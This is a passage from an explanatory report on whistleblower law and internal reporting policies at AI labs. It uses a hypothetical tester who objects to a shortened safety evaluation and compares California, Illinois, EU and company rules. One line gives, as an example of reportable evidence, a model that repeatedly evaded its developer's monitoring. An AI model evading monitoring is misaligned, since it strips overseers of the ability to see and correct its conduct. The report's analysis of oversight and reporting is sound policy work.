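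The Directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. It applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, so Joan would be covered under a European employment contract even if she lived outside Europe, but not under a Californian one.

She could report inside the company, to a public authority, or both. Companies with 50 or more staff must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the company or the authority fails to act properly, she can go public and remain protected. She can also do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest, though countries apply this differently. As in California, the employer must show that any harm to her was unrelated to the report.

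Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers a report that concerns only risks from a model the lab uses internally. Transformer notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could arise long before a model's release, when whistleblowers may be vital to identifying them.

The AI Office has its own reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a model's provider. They can send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Joan might not get her confirmation until the day the model came out. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the Directive covered the AI Act, expected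 reports to national authorities to carry stronger legal protection than reports made directly to Brussels.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, also covers culture inside labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, which commits them to promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). METR's summary lists examples such as letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving risk managers independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly, and not retaliating against employees who take information to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes another example, which is telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website.

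Measure 8.3 is the only one of these rules that directly addresses ordinary disagreement. But a signatory could follow every example and still have a head of testing who resents questions. An employee would also find it very hard to prove that her lab's risk culture was unhealthy.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Republican and Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), from August, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The whistleblower bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending in early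 January 2027.

According to Luskin, the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report in good faith, without any threshold of deaths or damage. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* quotes the bill as covering any "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. That wording would cover Joan much more easily than SB 53's would.

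### Three reports compared

Employees at a large developer might make three reports. The first is that the lab released a model after six days of testing when its framework requires fourteen. The second is Joan's, that six days were not "adequate", and the third is the engineer's view that the company should stop training larger models.

| Report | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
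| Broken commitment | Yes, for any employee who tells a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a government agency | Uncertain before 2028, unless the lab also made false statements or created a specific danger | Probably, as a suspected breach of the AI Act |
| Weak test | Probably for Joan; doubtful for staff outside safety roles | Probably, if she believes in good faith that there is a specific danger and tells a superior or an agency | Probably, if the lab is about to release the model in Europe |
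| Stop training larger models | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No, unless the training breaks EU law |

Joan's protection in California may depend on how she words her report. "Six days was too short" is only an opinion about method. If she writes that the score was still rising and that the model may be able to help someone make a biological weapon, she describes a danger. If she adds that the framework requires adequate testing and that this testing was inadequate, she also describes a possible breach. She should include both, because a court might decide that no breach could occur before the release.

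Whether the law protects her also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects her if she goes to her manager. It may not protect her if she first talks to a colleague who ran the same tests, because that colleague may have no authority to investigate or correct anything. Most people would probably consider talking to the colleague the safest step.

In Europe, Joan can point to standards more specific than the word "adequate". According to METR, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release. The Code also says that signatories will often need "at least the state of the art" in their methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and a score that is still rising rules out very little. These standards would help her show that she had reasonable grounds, though they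 are not fixed legal minimums.

The engineer has no such standard. A general belief that larger models are too dangerous does not identify a specific danger, and no law forbids the company from training them. He would have a stronger case if he had evidence about a particular model, for example that it had repeatedly evaded its developer's monitoring. In California he would also need to be a covered employee or show that the lab had broken the law.

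### Does legal protection change behaviour?

In the decision rule, a good law lowers q, the chance of retaliation, because managers have more reason to avoid it. It also lowers R, the harm from retaliation, because a court may repair some of it. Suppose Joan starts with the original numbers, 10 for reporting and 15 against. She thinks a lawsuit would give her an even chance of recovering 80% of what she lost, so R falls from 50 to 30, qR falls from 15 to 9, and she reports. But if the effort of writing up the evidence and arguing about it adds 2, the total against reporting is 11 and she stays silent.

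Legal protection has less effect on p, the chance that a report changes something. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make them change what they are doing.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested protection in a laboratory game with employers, employees and prosecutors. Critics of whistleblower laws had worried that poor performers would make false accusations to protect their jobs. The researchers compared easily obtained protection, which depended on what the employee claimed to believe, with stricter protection, which depended on the facts. Easily obtained protection led to more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less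 reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. Stricter protection reduced these problems.

The same thing could happen at a regulator that can investigate only ten reports a year and can't tell in advance which are sound. If it receives 20 reports, 16 of them sound, it will investigate about eight sound ones. If a new law raises the total to 60 reports, 30 of them sound, it will investigate only about five sound ones, even though more people have reported real problems.

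A lab researcher's weak report would more often be an honest mistake than a fraud, and the experiment is less informative about honest mistakes. A strict factual standard would also suit AI labs badly, because Joan can't know whether the model is dangerous until someone finishes the tests. If the law protected her only when she turned out to be right, she wouldn't know when she reported whether she was protected. SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard falls between the two in the experiment, since she needs evidence but not proof.

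There is little evidence from real workplaces. The studies that Near, Dworkin and Miceli reviewed in 1993 suggested that legal sanctions had done little to encourage whistleblowing, though those laws differed from SB 53. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program has led to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch, but it also offers financial rewards, so the total doesn't show what protection alone achieves. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, told Transformer that whistleblower laws often lead companies to improve their internal channels. If so, a count of lawsuits would miss that benefit.

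Some direct evidence on AI labs may come soon. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. This won't show how many people kept quiet, and some of them may never have heard of the law. SB 53 requires labs to notify only covered employees of their rights under section 1107.1, so the engineer might never learn that he can report a broken framework commitment.

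### Should the law protect more people and more reports?

One argument for broader protection is that people in many different jobs can discover dangers. A contractor who tests models may see the same rising score as Joan, and an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that someone has disabled a safeguard. A narrow definition also discourages people whom the law does protect, because they cannot be sure it covers them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* criticises California's $10,000 penalty as far too small next to the six-figure pay of lab staff, and calls for response deadlines like Europe's.

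The list of dangers has gaps too. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law focused on public health might not clearly cover AI systems that are dangerously good at persuasion. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation, which companies must assess under the EU's Code of Practice.

But executives fear that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that a company would become unmanageable if the law protected every disagreement. A manager might hesitate to remove a poor performer who had filed a vague complaint. Leaks could also endanger the public, as they would if Joan sent a newspaper the prompts that raised her score.

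The fear of leaks is mainly a reason to be careful about who may receive a report, and a much weaker reason to exclude contractors or require 50 victims. California already exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing those reports. The state could protect many more people without letting any of them give secrets to the press. The Illinois clause that names no recipient carries more risk. The EU Directive handles this better because it protects disclosing a trade secret only when doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

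Weak reports are harder to deal with, because employees often lack the evidence that would make a report strong. Expert staff at the receiving agency, which LawAI recommends, would help because they could quickly tell a report about a rising biological risk score from a complaint about a missed promotion. Without them, broader protection could bring in more good reports than the agency can recognise.

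## What do the labs' own reporting policies promise?

A lab writes its own reporting policy, so the policy can protect more people and more kinds of concern than the law requires. It can also address whether the model gets tested for longer, which is what Joan cares about. A court could decide whether the lab had punished her for a protected report, but longer testing is mainly up to people at the lab. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their policies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, though each had described its rules in a survey.

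### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's first published reporting policy (OpenAI, 2024) was three pages long and stressed employees' responsibility to report misconduct. In January 2026, the company replaced it with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), which has a separate route for AI safety concerns. These include any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. One example in the policy is "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes", so an employee could report that testing was too short without accusing anybody of breaking a rule.

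| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in ordinary discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who examines it | An investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether anyone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
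| What the reporter hears | Acknowledgment within two business days (a target), then an update within 30 days | That the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Who settles it | The investigator and the "appropriate manager" agree on the outcome | Compliance, or whoever it passes the concern to: senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |

The deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure, so Joan could report her concern on the day the head of testing stopped the tests and hear nothing back before the release. California law requires monthly updates for some staff. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not mention these updates, though OpenAI may send them anyway.

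Joan's case also depends on what the people approving the release know. If they know that testing stopped on day six with the score still rising, Compliance could conclude that they made the decision properly and close the case, even if the decision was wrong. Her case is much stronger if they saw only the final score, because they lacked information they needed. She should therefore begin her report with what the decision-makers don't know. OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which is fair, but it leaves an employee with little to say to well-informed people who have made a bad decision.

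A clear breach of the safety framework can count as either misconduct or an AI safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, among AI safety concerns. An employee who sees that the lab tested for six days instead of fourteen will rarely know whether that was intentional. Her report might lead to an investigation with deadlines or a review without them.

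OpenAI's policy has no appeal on either route, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, and it may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations. The policy doesn't list the board among those who can receive a report, although OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to a board member or committee. Under the policy, an employee who thinks an executive rushed a launch has to trust Compliance to raise the concern with someone above that executive. AIWI considers it unclear how independent Compliance is of the executives.

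### What OpenAI promises people who report

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reducing someone's responsibilities and "intentionally isolating" them, so it covers the subtle retaliation that lab staff told AIWI they expected. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This is reasonable, since reporting a concern should not protect anyone from criticism of poor work, but a resentful manager could describe almost anything short of dismissal as performance management.

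Thirty to 45 days after some investigations close, OpenAI may ask the person who made the report whether they have suffered retaliation. It gives harassment and discrimination cases as examples. It also states that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, so someone who raises one might never be asked.

OpenAI's policy lets staff go to outside authorities, including Congress, at any time without telling the company. Including Congress may go further than SB 53 does. But AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says so, and that American technology companies typically keep the right to dismiss people at will. An employee might therefore have no claim if OpenAI broke a promise that went further than the law.

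OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A European appendix explains when the law may protect people who go public.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025 and has since revised it. The Future of Life Institute assessed the version dated March 24, 2026. Anthropic has not published its separate internal policy on reporting breaches of law, company policies and standards.

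Under the December version, as described in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Employees could report anonymously through a system run by an outside company, NAVEX. A report about the officer himself went to Anthropic's president. This kept him from judging a complaint about his own conduct, but employees might still doubt that the president, a fellow executive, would judge him impartially.

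The revision added reporting channels, which Anthropic told the institute include a board member or board committee. It also said that the people who handle reports include AI experts. They can open an investigation and hire outside experts without asking management. The institute still gave the policy 0 out of 10 on each of four measures, which were having a separate channel for complaints about executives, acknowledging a report within seven days, giving feedback within three months and allowing an appeal. This suggests that an Anthropic employee would know more about who might examine her concern than about when she would get an answer or how she could challenge it.

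The revision also added a way to ask informally about a possible violation. This would suit Joan better than a formal report, because the rule she has in mind depends on the word "adequate". She could ask whether six days were adequate without first deciding that they weren't.

A policy built around a framework covers only what the framework requires. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic for retreating, in version 3.0 of its framework, from its commitments to pause development. An employee who believed the company should have paused might once have reported a breach, but under a looser commitment her concern may count only as a disagreement. The framework also changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, more than three months after the date of the reporting policy that the institute assessed. An employee would have to check which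 version applied when the company made the decision she wants to report.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed

Google DeepMind has no public reporting policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and it covers outside workers as well as employees. Google gave more detail in a Future of Life Institute survey in late 2025, saying its policy covered pressure to compromise safety standards, and credible safety concerns even when nobody had broken a rule. It also appears to have promised an acknowledgment within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the employee could take the matter to more senior people or to a regulator. Those would be the best deadlines at any of these companies, though only the acknowledgment would be due within nine days. In 2026 Google replied only that nothing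 had changed.

Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which is available to staff and summarised in its public code of conduct. In mid-2026 it was still developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Under that procedure, every report would eventually reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who could act on it. But if the Chief AI Officer had pushed for an early release, he would receive any complaint about it, and Meta's answer mentions no exception.

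xAI answered the 2025 survey but not the 2026 one. The only listed concerns that its policy explicitly covered were violations of laws and regulations, so neither Joan nor the engineer who wants his company to stop training larger models could be sure of using it. Employees could report to a manager, HR, the legal department or a public authority. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it set no deadlines.

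### How the Future of Life Institute scored the policies

In its Summer 2026 index, the institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good reporting system, most of them drawn from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU Whistleblowing Directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

The order of the top three means very little. The institute sorted the features into five groups and appears to have weighted each group equally, although one group has eight features and another has four. A simple average of all 29 scores is about 5.9 for both Google and Anthropic and 5.8 for OpenAI.

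The institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score can mean that a company has a bad policy or that it keeps a good one private. This scoring method is a sensible way to encourage disclosure, but the scores are a poor guide for an xAI employee, who may be able to read rules that the institute could not.

Google's and Meta's scores rest largely on their survey answers, and a company that describes its policy in a survey can score higher than one that publishes it. The survey asked whether the policy protected people who went to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels failed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all answered "full". The institute gave Google 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0 for protecting disclosure to the media. Outside Europe, OpenAI's published policy protects reports to authorities but not to the press. Google received the highest score of the three,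 although nobody outside the company can check its answer against the text of its policy.

Meta scored 10 for protecting reports about breaches of its safety framework, even though it said it was still developing the procedure for such reports. Its existing policy may already protect them, but the public cannot confirm that.

Two of OpenAI's scores also don't match its policy. It got 0 for letting investigators communicate with an anonymous reporter, although its Integrity Line allows this, and 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, although its policy doesn't include one. Swapping the two scores would leave OpenAI's average unchanged, but an employee who relied on the published scores would wrongly expect a safe way to report an executive.

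### The scores and the six criteria of fairness

The institute did not design its index around Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, but most of them have a rough counterpart in it.

| Criterion | Closest feature in the index | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Feedback to reporters within three months | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom from bias | An impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
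| Accuracy | Independent investigators with technical expertise and enough resources | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Correctability | An appeal to an independent body | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | None | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ethicality | Confidentiality for reporters and others they name | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

OpenAI scored 10 for consistency, but its deadlines do not apply to safety concerns. Google's score of 2 is puzzling if the company did promise an outcome within 90 days. The institute may have discounted that promise because it could not read it.

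The companies score highest on confidentiality, though OpenAI's 10 looks generous. AIWI found that only the European appendix to OpenAI's policy requires the company to get a reporter's consent before revealing her identity more widely. For an employee in California, OpenAI promises to share her name on a "strict need-to-know basis", but the company decides who that includes.

The labs' policies do worst on appeals. Only Google scored above zero, and the only right to escalate it described in its survey answers applies when the company misses a deadline. That would not help Joan if a reviewer answered her promptly but ignored the rising score. She would need someone new to look at the evidence, which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can request on appeal. For a lab worried about delay, a short appeal limited to new evidence or an overlooked fact would probably be enough.

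The people a dangerous model might harm are mostly outside the lab, and none of the index's 29 features covers whether anyone represents them when the company reviews a concern. A board committee might represent them, but it would first have to learn of the concern.

### Where the policies are strong and weak

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all scored 10 for listing the forms of retaliation they prohibit. Anthropic told the institute that its list includes exclusion from meetings, blacklisting within the industry and legal action, which are closer than dismissal to what lab staff say they fear. The same four companies scored 10 for protecting reports of broken safety commitments and of inadequate risk management. xAI scored 0 on all three measures. All five companies scored 10 for protecting people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. This protection matters a great deal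 to someone whose evidence is a trend on a graph, which can be misread.

OpenAI scored only 2 for protecting reports that the company had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed test results, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10. In the survey, OpenAI did not indicate that its policy explicitly covers misleading statements about AI capabilities. If the company lied to a regulator, an employee could still report that as a violation of law. Her protection would be less certain if the company misled an outside evaluator about a test, because that may be legal.

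The institute gave Meta a score of 0 on whether it exempts safety disclosures from confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. It also criticised Meta for enforcing such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case was not about testing models, but employees at Meta's AI division could reasonably conclude from it that the company enforces the agreements they sign.

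None of the companies scored any points for monitoring whether people suffer retaliation after a case closes. The institute's standard is at least twelve months of monitoring. OpenAI checks after 30 to 45 days, which earned no credit and is too early to catch much. A manager who resents a report could wait until the employee's annual review or the next time he assigns projects.

The companies also scored 0 for measuring how well their systems work, for rules on keeping and deleting records, and for independent certification. Across the five features in that group, the only score above 0 was Meta's 10 for training staff. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and to commission internal and external reviews of it. AIWI described this as the first such public commitment by a leading lab, but employees cannot see what the monitoring finds.

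### The campaign for published policies and results

AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former lab employees, legal experts and academics. It asks for two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its whole reporting policy, including who investigates, how long they have and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes results. AIWI's *AI Companies* suggests figures such as these:

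- how many reports the company received and resolved, and what it changed as a result
- how many reporters complained of retaliation, and what share of them later left
- how satisfied reporters were, and how many appealed
- what share of reports were anonymous
- how well staff know and trust the system

AIWI argues that a company loses nothing by publishing its policy, because procedures are not trade secrets, and that publication lets outsiders find weaknesses. AIWI's review of OpenAI's 2024 policy offers some support for this. The 2026 version at least partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them.

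Publishing a reporting policy also helps employees who can already read it on the company's internal network, because they can read the public copy without anyone at work knowing they are interested. One former insider told AIWI that the company automatically informed managers when someone took part in whistleblowing training.

Anthropic published its partial policy five months into the campaign. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

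No leading lab was regularly publishing results from its internal reporting system by the end of 2025, though during a review with METR, Anthropic had informally shared some information about how much its staff used the system. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Joan would learn more from the results of past reports than from more detail about the procedure. A policy she trusts can lower her estimate of q, the chance of retaliation, but it does little to raise her estimate of p, the chance of a change, because a lab can follow every step without acting on any concern. If she learned that the lab had received twenty safety concerns last year and run further tests in response to six, she could start to estimate p, though she would still need to know how many of the twenty were sound.

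Such figures are easy to misread, and AIWI itself notes that a low number of reports isn't necessarily good. Small numbers can also reveal who raised a concern. If a lab announced that it had rejected one concern about biological testing, everyone on Joan's team would guess whose it was. The lab could avoid this by combining several years' figures, or by giving detailed results only to the board and an outside auditor.

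After OpenAI dismissed three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. OpenAI's policy protects people who raise concerns but treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct, so an employee who raises a concern by disclosing such information depends on how the company chooses to apply the policy.

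### The 70% test

The Future of Life Institute has also proposed a way to judge whether people trust these policies. In its view, a healthy lab would have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agreed with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The evidence the institute lists for the labs is mostly lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and contract disputes, and includes no such survey.

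A company-wide average could hide low agreement among the employees who test models, the people most likely to discover a danger. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, including 100 testers. If 675 of the other 900 agree with the statement that they could report a danger without fear, but only 25 of the testers do, exactly 700 people agree and the lab passes.

The question also doesn't measure whether employees think raising a concern would change anything. Someone who expects her managers to listen politely and do nothing can truthfully agree that she is not afraid. The survey would miss frightened people who had already left, and employees who suspect that an "anonymised" survey isn't anonymous might give the answer they think the company wants.

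The institute counts a lack of public leaks as another good sign, reasoning that employees don't need to go to the press if their company deals with their concerns. But there may also be no leaks because employees are too frightened to talk to anyone.

A better survey would report the answers of safety and testing staff separately, if those groups were large enough to keep individuals anonymous. It would also ask whether staff expected the lab to act on a sound concern, and whether they had kept quiet about one in the past year. An outside body could run the survey at several labs with the same wording, so that the results could be compared.

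## Which kinds of reporting channel do people use?

An AI lab could let staff raise safety concerns through a hotline, a survey or a formal right to object to a release. The labs publish almost nothing about how staff use such channels, but other industries have run them for years. Employees in those industries often prefer to tell a manager. They use hotlines mostly for personnel complaints and seldom file formal dissents. But pilots and other aviation workers file tens of thousands of safety reports a year, partly because filing one can spare them a penalty.

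### Why a quiet hotline is not reassuring

Public companies in the United States have had to run internal reporting systems since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. The records came from NAVEX, which provides Anthropic's anonymous channel. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller.

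The differences were modest. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes the researchers' estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in the use of internal reporting systems went with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less in total settlements. Reports may have helped managers fix problems before anyone sued, but well-run companies may also be better at encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. The researchers adjusted for related differences between companies, which reduces but does not remove this problem. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the same researchers' finding that companies with rapid growth or weak governance were less likely to use their systems actively. AI labs have grown very fast, so a little-used hotline at one of them would not be surprising.

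The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. Two reports in a year could mean four problems with half reported, or forty with 5% reported. Stubben and Welch write in NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that many executives told compliance staff their goal was zero reports. A company can get zero reports by not telling employees that the hotline exists. NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from this argument, but the arithmetic is correct.

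Managers can have other reasons to discourage use of a hotline. Reports create written records that a court could demand, and an employee who expects to be dismissed might file one to gain legal protection.

Probably few of the two million reports resembled Joan's. Human resources matters, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of them, and workplace safety 8.1%. Accounting, which the law required the systems to cover, made up only 0.7%. Stubben and Welch could not read what people had written, so they can't say how many reports questioned a technical decision. Their study gives good reason to want a hotline that people use, but it is weak evidence that a hotline would lead people to report a dispute about test methods.

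### Anonymity in a small team

Anonymity helps most when many people could have made the report. If 300 employees know that the lab tested for six days when its framework required fourteen, an anonymous report of the breach doesn't reveal who made it.

Joan's evidence is different because it could identify her even in an anonymous report. Suppose only Joan and two colleagues know that the score rose again on day six after a change to the prompts. If the report mentions the change, the head of testing has three suspects. If Joan questioned the test at a meeting the day before, he can easily guess that she sent it. Her two colleagues also come under suspicion for a report they didn't make.

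She could leave out the change to the prompts, but then an investigator would have only a complaint that testing was too short. The details that help an investigator check her report also make her easy to identify. A confidential channel may suit her better than an anonymous one, because someone outside her reporting chain could know her name, ask her questions and decide how much to pass on, though she would have to trust that person.

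### Hiding real answers among false ones

A survey can protect people even if a manager sees their individual answers. In a method called hard garbling, the survey software records every "yes" unchanged but switches a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". A manager who sees a "yes" beside an employee's name can't tell whether the employee gave that answer or the software changed it.

The method still reveals how many people really answered "yes". If t is the true share of "yes" answers and the computer flips a share g of the "no" answers, then

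observed rate = t + (1 − t)g

which rearranges to

t = (observed rate − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a lab asks 100 employees whether they have kept quiet about a safety concern in the past year. The computer flips 20% of the "no" answers to "yes", and the results contain 28 "yes" answers. The share of people who really answered "yes" is t = (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.1, or 10 people. The computer flipped 18 of the other 90 answers, so someone with a recorded "yes" has only a 36% chance (10 out of 28) of having given that answer.

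That protection is incomplete, since the chance for a randomly chosen employee was 10%. Flipping half of the "no" answers would lower the 36% to 18% but also make the estimate of t less precise.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their direct supervisors and randomly assigned them to nine groups with different combinations of methods, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. The last column of the table applies the increases they found to the rates under direct questions.

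| Subject | Rate under direct questions | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |

Boudreau and colleagues found no significant overall increase in reporting from two other methods, which were having interviewers spend time building rapport and not recording which team a worker belonged to. Leaving out the team also kept the researchers from seeing where the harassment was happening. When the survey did record teams, they could tell that the problem went well beyond a few managers and that victims were often isolated in their teams, so a company that waited for a second complaint from the same team would miss many victims.

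The researchers had no independent record of what supervisors had done, so they couldn't check the workers' reports. Still, it seems more likely that garbling brought out true answers than that it led workers to invent so many false ones. AI researchers face different dangers from garment workers, but they too may doubt that a survey is anonymous, and garbling protects them even if the answers leak.

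A garbled survey works poorly for small groups. If the computer gives each "no" a 20% chance of becoming a "yes", a team of ten with no concerns at all will produce three or more "yes" answers about a third of the time. The survey also covers only the questions the lab thought to ask. Joan's report contains a curve, a set of prompts and an argument about what they mean, and no computer could attach convincing copies of those to randomly chosen colleagues. The lab could learn from a garbled survey that many testers had doubts about recent tests, but somebody would then have to find out which tests and why.

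Random checks could give a detailed report some of the same cover. If the lab had an independent team rerun one in five tests, chosen at random, a rerun of Joan's test would not prove that anyone had complained about it.

### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give up anonymity when they file a differing professional opinion, which asks a panel to review a technical, legal or policy position the agency has already settled. While a document is still in draft, its reviewers can instead formally refuse to agree, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. A draft can have many reviewers, such as the ten inspectors and supervisors who reviewed one inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*.

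It matters who chooses the review panel. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008), the director of the NRC office that regulates reactors, appointed three people to review an objection to how NRC staff were closing a safety issue common to many reactors. He may therefore have been choosing who would judge his own staff's work. The head of testing would be in the same position if he picked the people who reviewed Joan's objection.

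An objection can also come too late. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for ten days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. Staff filed differing professional opinions against the decision after the NRC agreed. A review that took 120 days, the maximum that an NRC (2002) panel endorsed, would have ended long after the 62 days were up. Non-concurrence avoids this problem because people use it before the decision.

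The 2002 panel also recommended adding an appeal, which the programme now has, and rewarding people for submitting opinions. The NRC's 2023 directive introduced a rapid resolution process and let deputy directors decide cases, so that fewer cases would wait for the most senior officials. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended still faster decisions and "off-ramps" that let people resolve a dispute without escalating it. Off-ramps save time when both sides are satisfied, but at a lab with a launch date they could be used to talk Joan out of her objection.

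Staff seldom use either route, perhaps because supervisors settle nearly everything in conversation or because people are afraid to file. As with a hotline, the number of filings alone can't show which explanation is right. But even a rarely used formal process leaves a record that others can request, unlike an informal conversation. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman for the non-concurrences that staff had filed during a sweeping revision of the agency's rules. A lab's board or a regulator could ask for the same kind of record.

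### NASA after the Columbia accident

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit but never got them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven crew members.

The engineers had spoken up. A NASA (2013) case study describes emails that managers never answered, requests too vague to act on and heated arguments that led to nothing. Nobody was sure which group was responsible for the issue. The case study raises the possibility that the engineers should have submitted a formal request called a "chit", which would have forced an official response.

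According to a later NASA account, the engineers had also given managers an assessment that warned of high uncertainty but indicated "no safety of flight issue". One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, was still worried and tried a second time to get images, but his ambiguous emails confused the recipients. Joan could make the same mistake if she signs a summary saying that the score was below the threshold and mentions the rising curve only in a note. The people approving the release may then reasonably think she is satisfied. She should write that she objects, what she wants done and by what date.

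NASA later set up a process for such objections. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires three things of a dissent:

- It rests on a sound rationale.
- The person judges it important enough for higher management to review.
- The person specifically asks NASA to record and resolve it.

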